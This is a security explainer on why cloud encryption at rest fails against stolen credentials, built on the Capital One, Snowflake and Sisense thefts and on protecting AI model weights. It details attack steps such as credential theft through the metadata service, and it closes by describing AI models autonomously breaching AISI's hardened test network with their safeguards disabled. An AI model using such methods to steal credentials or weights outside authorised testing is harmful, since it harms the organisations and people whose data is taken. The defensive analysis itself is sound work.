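# Why cloud encryption at rest does not stop data theft with stolen credentials, and what would protect AI model weights

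## How cloud storage encryption decides who can read a file

Cloud storage is disk space that a company rents from a provider such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google and reaches over a network. The large providers use encryption at rest, which means they turn each file into ciphertext, unreadable without the right key, before writing it to disk. When a caller with permission requests the file, the provider decrypts it and sends it. This protects the disks well but does much less against a thief with a working login, because the provider decrypts files for the thief too, as happened at the American bank Capital One in 2019.

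AI developers use the same kind of storage for model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who has a readable copy of the weights, and the code and hardware to run them, can run the model without repeating the training. Whether someone who steals a working credential can get a readable copy depends on what the cloud provider checks before it decrypts a file.

S3, the storage service from Amazon Web Services (AWS), is a good example because AWS documents the checks in detail. Other large clouds work in broadly the same way but have different rules for keys.

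### Roles and temporary credentials

An AWS customer's account holds its files, its identities and usually its encryption keys. Files in S3 sit in named containers called buckets. To read a file, a caller needs an identity with permission to do so. For most machines, that identity is a role in Identity and Access Management (IAM), the AWS permission system. AWS's *IAM roles* defines a role as an identity with specific permissions that anyone who needs it can take on. A role has no password. Its trust policy, an attached document, lists who may take it on, such as a person, a program on a rented server, another AWS service, or someone who has signed in through a company directory. A separate permissions policy lists what the role may do, such as read every file in a certain bucket.

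Whoever takes on a role receives temporary credentials, which consist of an identifier, a secret key and a session token. A role session lasts at most twelve hours, or one hour if the caller used one role to take on another. These credentials work almost exactly like permanent ones except that they soon expire, according to AWS's *Temporary security credentials in IAM*. They are valid worldwide. When a company attaches a role to a rented server, every application on that server can obtain the role's credentials.

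That last property spares programmers from writing passwords into their code. It also means an intruder who controls any one program on the server may be able to get the role's credentials. Because the credentials expire quickly, the damage is limited if someone copies one only once. Expiry helps less against an intruder who stays on the server, since AWS issues a new credential shortly before the old one expires.

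### Envelope encryption

AWS keeps the most important keys, called master keys, in a separate service, the AWS Key Management Service. The service holds them inside hardware security modules, which are devices built to use a key without revealing it. According to AWS, a master key never leaves these modules unencrypted, so anyone who wants to use one has to send a request to the service.

A master key cannot encrypt a large file directly, because AWS limits such operations to data under 4 kilobytes. A file of model weights can run to many gigabytes. The solution is envelope encryption, which uses two keys. A data key encrypts the file, and the master key encrypts the data key:

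ciphertext = Encrypt(data key, file)

encrypted data key = Encrypt(master key, data key)

The storage service keeps the encrypted file and the encrypted data key together. It does not need to hide the encrypted data key, because no one can decrypt it without the master key. To move its files to a new master key, a company can re-encrypt just the data keys, which are 32 bytes each in S3, without re-encrypting terabytes of files.

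When a customer uploads a file under this scheme, S3 requests a new data key from the key service, which returns a readable copy and an encrypted copy. S3 encrypts the file with the readable copy, removes that copy from memory and stores the encrypted copy with the file.

### One read request from start to finish

Suppose a server needs to load a file of model weights from S3, and the file is protected by a master key in the key service. The server runs under a role, called "data-reader" here after the worked example in AWS's *Forward access sessions* (2025). Its request for the file goes through six steps.

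1. The server writes a request for the file and signs it. It does not send its secret key. It uses the secret to derive a signing key, valid for one service in one region on one day, and computes from that key and the request a signature that nobody could produce without the secret.

2. S3 repeats the calculation and compares the results. If they match, and the request is in most cases no more than five minutes old, AWS treats it as coming from data-reader. S3 then gathers the policies that bear on the request. AWS, in *How Amazon S3 authorizes a request*, gives the order: first the rules of the account that the caller belongs to, then those of the account that owns the bucket, then those of the account that owns the file. Without a valid permission the caller gets an "Access Denied" error.

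3. S3 sends the encrypted data key to the key service and requests its decryption. It makes this request in the name of data-reader, using a mechanism that passes the caller's identity from one AWS service to another.

4. The key service checks whether data-reader may decrypt with that master key. If so, it decrypts the data key and returns it to S3.

5. S3 decrypts the file with the data key, then removes the key from memory as soon as it can.

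6. S3 sends the readable file to the server over an encrypted connection.

The server never handled an encryption key, and it did not have to name one. *Do I need to specify the AWS KMS key when I download*, a support article on AWS re:Post, confirms that the caller needs only permission to decrypt. Some customers also let S3 reuse a bucket-level key for a limited time. AWS states that this cuts traffic to the key service by up to 99 percent. It also makes the key service's log less detailed, because the entries then identify the bucket instead of the individual file.

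Suppose a thief has copied data-reader's temporary credential and sends the same request from his own computer. He has the secret key, so he can compute a valid signature. The five-minute limit does not stop him, because he can sign a new request whenever he likes. S3 matches the signature, gathers the same policies and reaches the same decision. It passes the name data-reader to the key service, which confirms that data-reader may decrypt and returns the data key. S3 then decrypts the file and sends it to the thief over an encrypted connection, just as it did for the original request.

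The one change in the request is the network address it came from. A customer can write a policy that refuses requests from outside its own network, which might stop this thief. But the customer has to set up this access rule, and it does not involve encryption. None of the six steps establishes which machine sent the request or what software it was running. Attestation, a signed report from the hardware, is meant to provide that information.

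AWS documents this behavior. *Protecting data with server-side encryption* states that for a caller with valid permissions, "there is no difference in the way you access encrypted or unencrypted objects". A presigned URL, a web link that carries its own permission to fetch a file, also works the same way on both. Grzelak (2024) demonstrated this in *S3 Bucket Encryption Doesn't Work The Way You Think It Works*. He uploaded a one-word text file to a new bucket, confirmed that S3 listed it as encrypted with AES-256, a standard strong cipher, then downloaded it and got the word back in plain text.

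### Three arrangements for the keys

The storage service does the encrypting and decrypting, so AWS calls this server-side encryption. Customers can choose who controls the master key, and that choice determines whether the key service's permission check adds any protection beyond S3's own check.

| Arrangement | Who sets the key's rules | Does the caller need a separate permission to decrypt? | Can the customer see the key's use in its logs? |
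|---|---|---|---|
| Keys owned by the provider (the default) | AWS | No | No |
| The account's provider-managed key | AWS; the customer can view them | In form only: the key's rules already admit everyone in the account who may use S3 | Yes |
| Customer-managed key | The customer | Yes | Yes |

The oldest arrangement uses keys owned by the provider. In *Amazon S3 announces Server Side Encryption Support* (2011), AWS offered it as an option that customers requested for each file, with automatic decryption on retrieval. According to AWS's *Default encryption FAQ* (2025), S3 has applied it to all new uploads since January 5, 2023, at no charge and with no effect on speed. S3 encrypts each file with its own key, then encrypts that key with another key that it rotates regularly. A caller with permission to read the file needs nothing else to get it decrypted. In December 2020, Sallai ran the same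 download command on files stored under each arrangement for *Encryption options for S3 objects*, and could find no outward difference between this one and no encryption.

With the account's provider-managed key, the key service runs its own check, but a caller from the same account who has passed S3's check will normally pass this one too. AWS creates the key inside the customer's account and writes its policy, which the customer can read but not change. The policy, as posted by a user of AWS's question-and-answer forum, re:Post, lets every identity in the account that is authorized to use S3 decrypt with the key, provided the request comes through S3. It excludes callers from other accounts. A customer can also block the key by accident. In the same forum thread, someone could not open his own files because his company refused all requests from unfamiliar network addresses, including S3's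 internal call to the key service.

Only the customer-managed key adds a second permission check. When Sallai repeated his download as a user who could read the file but not use the key, S3 denied the request until he granted permission to decrypt. Grzelak's download also failed after he changed the key's policy to forbid all decryption. S3 returned an error instead of the ciphertext he had half expected, and he remarked that the whole system behaves more like access control than encryption. Sallai came to much the same view, having found no way to make S3 return the encrypted form of a file.

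This second lock is worth having and cheap (Sallai put it at a dollar a month per key, plus a charge for use). It stops a thief whose stolen role can read the bucket but has no rights over the key, and careless grants of broad read access are common enough that this will sometimes matter. It does nothing against a thief who has stolen the role that loads the weights, because that role needs both permissions for the model to start. AWS also requires the right to decrypt for uploading a file in parts, which is how customers upload very large files. A training job that only saves copies of its weights will therefore often run under a role that can use the key to decrypt, even if that role can't read the bucket.

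AWS offers two further server-side options. One encrypts each file twice, mainly for customers whose rules require two layers, and S3 removes both layers for any caller with permission. The other requires the customer to supply its own key with every upload and download. Sallai compares this key to a password. A stolen role alone would not be enough to read such a file, but the machine that loads the file must have the key. In April 2026 AWS disabled this option by default for new buckets.

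### What encryption at rest protects against

AWS's *Protecting data with encryption* narrowly defines "at rest" as the time data sits on disks in Amazon's data centers, and that is roughly what the encryption protects. Someone who steals a disk from a data center, or buys a discarded one that nobody wiped, gets ciphertext and encrypted data keys. The master key needed to decrypt those keys is stored elsewhere, in a hardware module.

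Like the disk thief, a provider employee who can handle the disks but cannot call the key service learns nothing from them. AWS states that it designed the key service's key stores to prevent anyone, including its own operators, from seeing readable keys or using them without the customer's permission. But S3's servers still briefly hold the readable data key and the readable file during each download, so the customer still has to trust the software on those servers and the people who maintain it.

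Encryption also gives the customer a way to delete data. If a company destroys a master key, every file under that key becomes unreadable, including copies on forgotten backup disks. AWS cannot recover a deleted key, so it imposes a waiting period of seven to thirty days in case the deletion was a mistake. A customer that supplied its own key material can remove that material immediately. Customers can delete data this way only if they manage their own keys. Destroying a key also does not protect a file that a thief has already downloaded, because the thief's copy is in plain text.

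These protections are real, and they partly explain why auditors insist on encryption at rest. Grzelak, writing for the security company Plerion, says that every cloud standard requires it and every auditor looks for it, often in the belief that it prevents data theft. He cites no survey, and a security vendor has reason to put things strongly, but the belief is easy to form. *Creating an enterprise encryption strategy for data at rest* (Srivatsav, Di Fabio and Bhatnagar, 2022), an AWS guide for executives and compliance officers, opens with an intruder who gains access to a company's network and steals its data, and it presents encryption as one of the protections. Encryption does protect against an intruder who obtains the raw storage, but it does not hinder one who has taken over a role with permission to read the files.

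Encryption at rest is also easy to audit. An inspector can check a file's encryption status in minutes, because S3 lists it in its console, inventories and logs. Since 2023, S3's default settings have met the basic requirement for every new file, so passing now reveals little about how carefully a customer has set up access. An audit can even work against a more cautious customer. According to Grzelak, most auditors and all of AWS's own security tools fail to recognize files that the customer encrypted before upload, even though S3 could not decrypt those files for a thief.

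### How weights differ from customer records

Most advice on cloud encryption is written for data like customer records. A bank may hold a hundred million of these records, but its software needs only a few at a time, such as when it shows a customer's balance or approves a payment. The bank can encrypt the most sensitive fields under separate keys and decrypt them one by one. Someone who requests all hundred million records in an afternoon stands out from normal traffic.

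Such measures are less useful for model weights, which are stored in a small number of very large files. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which a developer might divide into a few hundred files. One 32-byte data key can protect a sentence or a hundred gigabytes, so a thief may need only a few hundred requests to the key service to copy the entire model. Reading every file is also normal. To run the model, a server has to load the weights into the memory of its accelerators, the specialized chips that do the arithmetic, and the weights must be decrypted for the chips to use them. Some models use only a fraction of their weights for each word they produce, but the weights they use change from word to word, so operators generally keep the full set loaded.

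A developer must let the machines that run its model decrypt the weights, because each machine needs the complete weights in readable form every time it starts. A developer with millions of users runs a great many of these machines, and each holds a credential that S3 and the key service will accept.

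## Capital One and other thefts made with valid credentials

In March 2019 a thief used a credential of this kind to copy data on about 106 million people from Capital One's storage at AWS. The credential was temporary and belonged to a role attached to a firewall server. Capital One had encrypted the data at rest, but the thief's copy was readable.

### How the firewall gave up its credential

The thief, Paige Thompson, did not need inside access, though many people at first suspected that she had kept some from her earlier job as an engineer on S3. Krebs on Security's *What We Can Learn from the Capital One Hack* (2019) reported that security specialists had understood her methods for years.

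She started more than two years after leaving Amazon. According to the federal appeals court ruling in *USA v. Thompson* (Forrest and Sung, 2025), she scanned millions of internet addresses for AWS customers with vulnerable systems, then obtained credentials from those systems and saved them on her computer. At Capital One, the weak point was a web application firewall, a program that screens internet traffic before it reaches a company's own software. A source with direct knowledge of the investigation told Krebs on Security that a configuration mistake let her make the firewall relay requests to AWS's metadata service, which gives each rented server the current credentials for its role. In November 2019, AWS released a version of this service that is harder to exploit in this way.

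How much Thompson could take with the stolen credential depended on the role's permissions. FBI agent Martini (2019), in *Complaint for Violation of 18 U.S.C. § 1030(a)(2)*, describes three commands that Thompson saved in a file. The first fetched the credentials of the firewall's role, the second used them to list the bank's buckets, and the third copied the buckets' contents. The file also held the names of more than 700 buckets. Krebs on Security reported that the role could read every file in any of them, but Martini writes only that the commands worked on the buckets the role had permission to read.

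A firewall had access to credit card applications going back to 2005, with no apparent need for them. Amazon's chief security officer wrote to a US senator that Capital One had set permissions "likely broader than intended", according to CRN's *Senators Urge FTC Probe On 'Defective' AWS Cloud Services*. Amazon had an interest in blaming its customer, but the source who spoke to Krebs on Security gave the same explanation.

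Thompson did most of the copying on March 22 and 23. *Edmondson et al v. Capital One Financial Corporation et al* (2021), a complaint by five of the bank's customers, cites the bank's sworn answers for the amount she took, 1.75 terabytes. A model with 875 billion weights would be the same size at two bytes per weight. So a thief with one working credential has already copied about as much data from S3 as a very large model would take up, most of it in two days.

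### Four months without discovery

Capital One's logs recorded the theft. The bank told Martini that the firewall's role never listed buckets in normal operation. On March 22 it listed them several times, from addresses that Martini believed were exit points of Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. That day the role also copied a file that it did not touch at any other time between January 1 and July 20.

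According to the plaintiffs in *Edmondson et al v. Capital One Financial Corporation et al*, Capital One admitted in sworn answers that its systems or outsiders had alerted it to signs of the theft three times, on March 22, April 19 and May 20, and said it had investigated each alert. The May alert came from Amazon, which had received a handwritten warning that an open proxy, a server that relays other people's traffic, could reach the metadata service and the credentials there.

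On July 17, a stranger wrote to the bank's address for reporting security flaws about what looked like the bank's data on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The bank had not known of the theft until then. The file was Thompson's list of commands and bucket names, and the bank used it to find the theft within two days. The FBI had arrested her by July 29, when the bank announced the breach. The US bank regulator later fined Capital One $80 million over how the bank managed its move to the cloud, as Fortune (2020) reported.

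The government believes it recovered the data and has found no evidence that Thompson shared it or used it for fraud. The bank was lucky, because she had four months to do either.

### The other victims and the verdict

Thompson obtained credentials from at least 200 organizations and took data from at least 30 of them, including Capital One, according to Forrest and Sung. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2021) lists other victims, including a state agency, a public research university, a telecommunications conglomerate and a company that sells protection against data threats.

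Judge Forrest, who wrote the majority opinion, explains that Thompson downloaded data only if the credentials permitted it. This suggests that part of the gap between 200 and 30 is due to narrow permissions, which protected some of the other 170 or so, although some of them may have had nothing she wanted. Forrest's account of the crimes mentions no case in which encryption stopped her.

A jury convicted Thompson of wire fraud in June 2022, a charge that rested on the same weakness. Prosecutors argued that by sending commands with stolen credentials, she implicitly represented them as coming from users with permission. AWS's checks could not distinguish her commands from legitimate ones. The appeals court vacated her sentence in March 2025 as too light. According to CyberScoop's *Court reimposes original sentence for Capital One hacker*, the trial judge then imposed much the same sentence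 again, with time served and five years of supervised release, three of them in home confinement.

### What the bank said about encryption

When Capital One (2019) announced the breach, it said that it routinely encrypts its data, but that in this case the intruder's access "also enabled the decrypting of data".

This statement fits an ordinary download by a permitted role, in which S3 would have decrypted the data as usual. But the wording suggests something unusual, and a reader could easily take it to mean that Thompson had broken the encryption or found a key.

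It would help to know what kind of key the bank used and how a firewall's role came to have the right to decrypt. Neither fact appears in the FBI's complaint, the indictment or the bank's public statements. The known facts are compatible with more than one explanation:

- If Amazon owned the keys, or the bank used its account's provider-managed key, permission to read the files was in practice enough.
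- If the bank used a customer-managed key, someone at the bank must have given the firewall's role permission to decrypt, whether by name or through a rule that covered many roles at once.

Encryption before upload is less likely, because Thompson would then have copied ciphertext and had to find the keys elsewhere, and nobody involved has described her doing that. The plaintiffs in *Edmondson et al v. Capital One Financial Corporation et al* also say the bank advertised its Cloud Custodian tool as automatically encrypting all its data on AWS. Such a tool would most naturally turn on server-side encryption, but this is an inference, and it doesn't show which key was used.

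Others have guessed at how the data was decrypted. A commenter on the Krebs on Security article supposed that the role had permission to decrypt through the key service, which is plausible, but the comment offers no evidence. Schoening writes in a blog post about the breach that the attacker gained access to the encryption keys, but he gives no source, and the bank did not say this. Thompson wrote in a June 2019 chat that "its all encrypted", but she was talking about archiving the files, so she probably meant her own copy.

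The civil lawsuits come closest to describing the mechanism. The customers' complaint alleges that a role's credentials automatically decrypt whatever data the role may access, so that "one key unlocks both sets of doors". Server-side encryption works roughly this way, at least for a role that has every permission it needs. The investors' *Amended Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Federal Securities Laws* (2020) makes a broader allegation, that Capital One decrypted data for anyone with the bank's credentials, and quotes an expert who called its encryption "academic at best". If so, the bank had hardly restricted decryption at all.

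These are allegations by lawyers who wanted the bank to look careless. Capital One's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2020) repeats the investors' claim that Thompson's credentials "automatically decrypted all the data available". A court considering such a motion generally takes the facts in the complaint as given, so the bank did not admit the claim by repeating it. The customers' litigation was settled in 2022, so no court had to decide how the decryption happened. Trial testimony, or the forensic report the bank commissioned from the security company Mandiant, might still show how it did.

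What we can conclude from the breach depends on which kind of key the bank used. If it used a customer-managed key, decrypting the data required a separate permission, which the stolen role had. If it used one of Amazon's arrangements, Thompson needed no such permission. The breach is good evidence that encryption at rest does not stop a thief with a permitted role, but it is not evidence that a well-guarded customer-managed key would have failed too.

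### Why tokenization held

Capital One protected its most sensitive fields a second way, by replacing most Social Security numbers and account numbers with tokens. A token is a generated substitute that reveals nothing about the original without a separate method for converting it back. Capital One did not tokenize the rest of the record, such as the name, address, date of birth and credit history.

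Capital One said that the method and keys for unlocking the tokens were different from those used to encrypt the data, and that the tokenized data "remained protected". More than 99 percent of Social Security numbers were not exposed. The two protections can be compared unusually directly because the same thief took both kinds of data with the same credential. Encryption at rest protected none of the fields she copied, while the bank says tokenization protected every field it was applied to.

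Tokens are not inherently stronger than encryption. The bank generated its own cryptographically, and Schoening points out that a thief who also obtained their keys could have reversed them. The firewall's role opened the files but not the tokens, apparently because it could not use the token system, which the bank had deliberately kept separate. This evidence comes from the bank, and there is no sign that Thompson tried to attack the tokens. She may not have noticed that they were substitutes.

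The numbers that had not been replaced with tokens were exposed along with the other data. On the day the FBI filed its complaint, Martini put them at about 120,000 Social Security numbers and 77,000 bank account numbers. The bank announced higher figures that day, about 140,000 Social Security numbers and 80,000 bank account numbers, and also reported about one million Canadian Social Insurance Numbers.

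On January 27, 2021, a year and a half after the announcement, Capital One discovered that the stolen files also held the Social Security numbers of 4,678 people missing from these counts. In its filing in the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices*, the bank reported that this brought the number of "impacted customers" to 198,419. That total is much larger than its first count of 140,000 plus the 4,678. It may include people who lost only a bank account number, or the bank may have revised its first count in the meantime. The filing does not explain the difference, so 198,419 should not be quoted as the number of exposed Social Security numbers.

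Capital One's *Notice of Data Breach* (2019), the letter the bank sent to people whose numbers Thompson had obtained, contains the best clue to why some numbers had no tokens. One version told recipients that she had taken their Business Tax Identification Number, "which was your Social Security number". In the United States, people who run a small business in their own name often use their Social Security number for its taxes. An applicant for a business card could therefore have entered it in a field meant for a company's number, where a rule for tokenizing Social Security numbers would not have applied.

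This explanation fits the letter, but the bank did not state it, and a second version of the letter says only that the thief obtained the recipient's Social Security number. Schoening similarly writes that the bank's policy did not cover an "employee ID" field, which sometimes contained a Social Security number. He may have meant an employer identification number, the usual tax number for a business, which would match the bank's letter. He also says that the policy left out Canadian numbers, which have a slightly different format. He cites no source for either point, and his is the only explanation available for the million Canadian numbers.

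Capital One took eighteen months to find another 4,678 numbers, which also suggests that it did not know every field where its customers' numbers were stored. Tokenization protects only the data that its owner has found and labeled. This should be less of a problem for model weights, because a developer knows which files contain them.

Tokenization would not work for model weights, because a model cannot calculate with substitutes for them. A bank's software can often use a substitute for a Social Security number, for instance to check whether two records belong to the same person. A developer could still adopt Capital One's separation, so that the identity that can reach the files cannot also decrypt them, but the server that runs the model has to do both.

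### Snowflake and Sisense

In spring 2024 a criminal group began using stolen usernames and passwords to log in to customers' accounts on Snowflake, a cloud service where companies store and analyze their data. Snowflake encrypts customer data at rest by default, but it decrypts what it needs to answer a query from a logged-in user, so encryption again failed to prevent large-scale theft.

Mandiant, which investigated the thefts for Snowflake, described them in *UNC5537 Targets Snowflake Customer Instances for Data Theft and Extortion* (2024). Malware on the computers of employees and contractors had collected the passwords, in some cases as early as 2020, and the customers had never changed them. The accounts did not require a second proof of identity at login, such as a code from a phone, and did not restrict which network addresses could connect. Mandiant and Snowflake warned roughly 165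 organizations that they might be affected. In July 2024, AT&T disclosed that thieves had copied call and text records for nearly all its mobile customers from its Snowflake account.

At Capital One, Thompson took a machine's temporary credential, and she would have lost access within hours if she had not been able to fetch a new one. The Snowflake thieves used people's passwords, some of them years old. Encryption stopped neither theft, because in both cases the service treated the thief as a permitted user. Snowflake lets customers add their own encryption key, but it uses that key to answer queries from anyone who has logged in. It is not publicly known how many of the 165 organizations lost data, or whether any had added such a key.

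The theft from Sisense, which makes software for analyzing business data, also came to light in 2024. Sources told the journalist Brian Krebs, whom Grzelak quotes, that the attackers first entered the company's code repository and found a credential for its S3 storage there. The sources said the attackers then used access to S3 to copy several terabytes of customer data, apparently including millions of access tokens, along with email passwords and the certificates that websites use to prove their identity.

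Commentators argued about whether Sisense had turned on encryption for its buckets, and some thought encryption would have prevented the theft. Grzelak replied that nobody could tell from the theft whether encryption was on, and that it probably didn't matter if the attackers had downloaded the files from S3. By then, AWS had been encrypting all new uploads for more than a year, so any files Sisense had added since January 2023 were almost certainly encrypted at rest. It is still unknown which keys protected the older files and exactly what the stolen credential was permitted to do.

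The Sisense theft also put other companies at risk, because much of what the attackers copied was credentials. The US government's cybersecurity agency advised Sisense's customers to reset any credentials they might have exposed to the company. Even a customer that had configured its own storage perfectly could lose data if it had given Sisense a credential to read that data.

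## The view that access permissions, not encryption, were at fault

One view of these thefts is that encryption did not fail. Encryption at rest protects against the theft of disks, and nobody stole a disk from Amazon or Snowflake. At Capital One, S3 correctly applied the permissions that the bank had written. On this view, the bank should have kept the thief from getting the credential, made it unusable from anywhere else, and given the firewall's role permission to read almost nothing, but it had no reason to change how it encrypted its data.

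### What Amazon and the regulator blamed

Amazon took this position within weeks. Its chief security officer, Stephen Schmidt, blamed the misconfigured firewall first and the role's broad permissions second in an August 2019 letter to Senator Ron Wyden, quoted by CRN. He wrote that the server-side request forgery Thompson had used on the firewall "was not the primary factor", because someone who had got that far might have reached the data in several other ways. According to SecureWorld, Amazon also promised to scan the public internet for its customers' firewalls.

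Senators Ron Wyden and Elizabeth Warren thought Amazon was accepting too little blame. They asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate and argued in *Wyden and Warren to FTC*, published by Wyden's office, that Amazon "shares some responsibility" for the theft. They wrote that Google had built in protection against this technique in 2013 and Microsoft in 2017, and that a researcher had prominently demonstrated the problem in 2014. Amazon called the letter baseless.

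The senators had a point. Schmidt had told Wyden that Amazon knew of no other noteworthy cases among its customers. The appeals court later counted at least 200 organizations whose credentials Thompson had obtained, which suggests that the weakness was more common than Amazon realized. Still, both sides were arguing about access, specifically whether the customer or the provider should have stopped the firewall from exposing its credential.

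The findings of the bank regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), support this view less clearly. Its *Consent Order* (2020), which imposed the $80 million penalty, faults Capital One for moving to the cloud without effectively assessing the risks. The order also lists weak network security controls, inadequate controls against data loss, poor handling of alerts, an internal audit that missed numerous gaps, and a board that did not hold managers to account. The bank neither admitted nor denied these findings. According to Mondaq, the OCC had fined only one other company under the same security guidelines, for $180,000 in 2005.

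The order mentions neither encryption nor the role's permissions. Its silence on encryption fits the view that encryption was not the problem, but its findings are so brief and general that neither omission is strong evidence. Its complaint about alerts is more about the bank failing to notice a theft than about badly set permissions.

### Less for each role to read

Least privilege means giving each identity only the permissions its work requires. If Capital One had limited the firewall's role to a single bucket for the firewall's own logs, Thompson's first command would still have fetched a working credential, but her second would have listed little and her third would have copied only some logs.

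An AI developer can apply the same principle so that most of its credentials give no access to the weights. Websites, billing systems and firewalls do not need to read them, and neither do most employees. The developer can also give each model its own role, so that a server running a small model cannot read the largest model's files.

Least privilege reduces the number of credentials that would let a thief copy the weights, but a thief who steals one from a server that loads the model still gets the whole model.

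### A metadata service that is harder to trick

A program could get the role's credentials from the original metadata service with an ordinary web request. Any software on the server that forwarded outsiders' requests could forward this one too, as Capital One's firewall did.

The second version, released in November 2019, requires a program to open a session first, as described in AWS's *Add defense in depth against open firewalls, reverse proxies, and SSRF vulnerabilities*. The program sends a PUT request, a type that websites and browsers seldom use, and receives a secret token that it must attach to every later request. The token lasts up to six hours and works only on the server where the session began. The service does not issue a token if the request carries the header that proxies normally add when they forward traffic. By default, the packet carrying the token also expires after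 one network hop, so a server misconfigured as a router discards the packet instead of forwarding it.

AWS studied other companies' firewalls and found that the vast majority, when misconfigured, would not relay a PUT request. If Capital One's firewall was typical and the bank had switched off the old version, the new version would probably have stopped Thompson at her first command.

That second condition matters because AWS left both versions on by default and described the old one as "fully secure" in the same announcement. Customers had to require the new version themselves, and could do so on each server. AWS also began marking each credential with the version that issued it, so customers could set a bucket to refuse credentials from the old version. Four years later, InfoQ (2023) reported that new types of AWS server would support only the new version, although customers could still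 turn the old one back on.

It is unclear how many servers still accept the old version. Datadog Security Labs, the research group of a company that sells cloud monitoring, said teams were slow to adopt the new one. The company's latest survey, *State of Cloud Security* (2026), gives no adoption rate.

Even with full adoption of the new version, which blocks requests relayed from outside, any software running on the server could still open a session with the metadata service. Datadog describes a family of malware called Shai-Hulud that spreads through hijacked software libraries and collects credentials from that service, among other places.

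### Credentials that expire

Short-lived credentials would have changed nothing at Capital One, because the firewall already had them and Thompson could keep fetching new ones.

Even a single session may last long enough for a thief to copy a model's weights. A connection of ten gigabits per second can carry a two-terabyte model in about 27 minutes, and a role session can last for hours. A developer could shorten its sessions, but a server that starts up slowly or restarts often still needs a credential that lasts long enough to load the whole model.

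Expiry helps more when a credential sits unnoticed in old code or on an infected laptop until someone finds it. Some of the passwords used in the Snowflake thefts were so old that a credential of the same age with a one-hour limit would have expired before the thieves could use it. This kind of theft is still common. In the summer of 2026, AI models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests, mostly by basic means, including exposed credentials, according to Martin (2026) in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*.

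### Rules about where a request comes from

A data perimeter is a group of restrictions that can include a rule refusing requests from outside the customer's own network. At Capital One, such a rule would very likely have blocked the requests that appeared to come through Tor, even though the credential was valid and its permissions were too broad.

Of the four measures, this one protects best against a copied credential. It also suits model weights, because the servers that load them are in known data centers and there is rarely a good reason to download a full set from anywhere else. A bank with thousands of employees, branches and outside contractors would find the same rule harder to work under.

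A stricter rule ties each credential to the machine that received it, so a thief cannot use it from another server on the same network. AWS enforces this for the session tokens of the new metadata service, but not automatically for the credentials that a program obtains with those tokens, so the customer has to add the rule.

Both rules depend on where the request comes from, so a thief who controls the right machine can satisfy them. Suppose an attacker slips malicious code into an update of a library that a developer uses on its model servers. The code runs on one of those servers, gets the role's credential in the normal way and requests the weights. Because the request comes from the permitted role, machine and network, S3 sends readable files. The attacker still has to move them out of the network, and an egress limit might slow him down.

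Attackers have many chances to do this. Datadog found that cloud applications depend on 149 outside libraries on average, and that 60 percent of organizations run library versions less than 24 hours old. It recommends waiting before installing new versions, because other programmers usually catch a hijacked library within a few hours. Waiting removes much of the risk from libraries, but not the risk from flaws in a developer's own software.

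### How well companies keep to the rules

All four measures depend on people setting permissions correctly and keeping them correct as staff, software and servers change. Datadog's 2026 survey covers thousands of organizations that use the three largest clouds. All are Datadog customers, and Datadog sells security products, but few other sources measure actual settings on this scale.

| Measure in 2026 | AWS | Google Cloud | Microsoft Azure |
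|---|---|---|---|
| Identities with long-lived keys whose key is over three years old | 30% | 29% | About 13% |
| Organizations whose software pipelines use only short-lived credentials | 54% | 22% | 5% |
| Organizations whose software pipelines use only long-lived credentials | 24% | 65% | 43% |

The pipelines in the table run on GitHub and automatically install a company's software in the cloud, so they usually hold broad permissions. Pipeline security is improving on AWS, but only 37 percent of organizations relied entirely on short-lived credentials for their pipelines in 2024. Old keys are becoming more common. In 2023, 20 percent of keys on AWS and about 17 percent on Google Cloud were over three years old.

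The share of organizations on AWS with data perimeters rose from 40 percent in 2025 to 55 percent in 2026. But Datadog counts an organization if even one of its policies contains one of the relevant conditions, so the share that protects all its sensitive data must be lower. Most rely on rules for individual buckets, which leave a company exposed each time someone creates a bucket and forgets to add a rule. Only 2.3 percent use the main type of policy that can cover many accounts at once.

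The survey found that 14 percent of organizations, up from 9 percent in 2025, run servers in their management account, which controls all their other AWS accounts. An intruder on one such server could take over the whole organization. The survey has no count of roles with excessive permissions, and this is its closest figure.

Attackers are also finding more ways into cloud systems. The median cloud service had 4 serious known vulnerabilities in February 2026 and 16 in November, an increase Datadog attributes to AI models that are good at finding them. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency added that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel", which supports the case for fixing permissions first. The rise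 in attacks also gives companies less time to find their mistakes before someone else does.

A leading AI developer ought to do better than the average Datadog customer, since it has more to lose and can afford a large security team. But Capital One, a large bank with a regulator, internal auditors and its own tool for checking cloud settings, still gave a firewall access to its customers' credit card applications.

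### A hardened network against AI attackers

*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in December 2026, describes how two OpenAI models broke into a test network called Zero Energy without human help. The network's builders had taken much more care than most companies do. Unlike earlier test networks, it had no weak point planted for the models to find.

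The network simulated a company that does sensitive commercial research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists its defenses, including separate corporate, management and research domains, a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and automated protection on individual machines. The security company SpecterOps helped build the network, and the NCSC helped review its design. Each model started on a machine with network access but no login to the company's systems, and had to steal a credential, the stored form of the research domain's administrator password.

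*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes. AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the network.

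Several conditions favored the models. AISI had disabled the safeguards that would normally make them refuse such work, according to its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). It had also switched off a Windows feature that shields stored credentials, because it did not run well in the simulation. The software lacked patches from September 2026 onward. A mistake in the router's settings let the models pose as machines inside the network, so they could reach protected services without first breaking into the company's outward-facing servers.

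The router mistake makes the result weaker evidence of the models' skill, but it also suggests that people struggle to keep permissions right. A specialist team worked for five months on a small network with no real users and still left open a path it had meant to close.

Zero Energy had no cloud identity services, so it did not test roles, buckets or data perimeters. Its result is discouraging about whether a company can prevent credential theft, but a well-written network rule might still have stopped a thief from using the stolen credential elsewhere.

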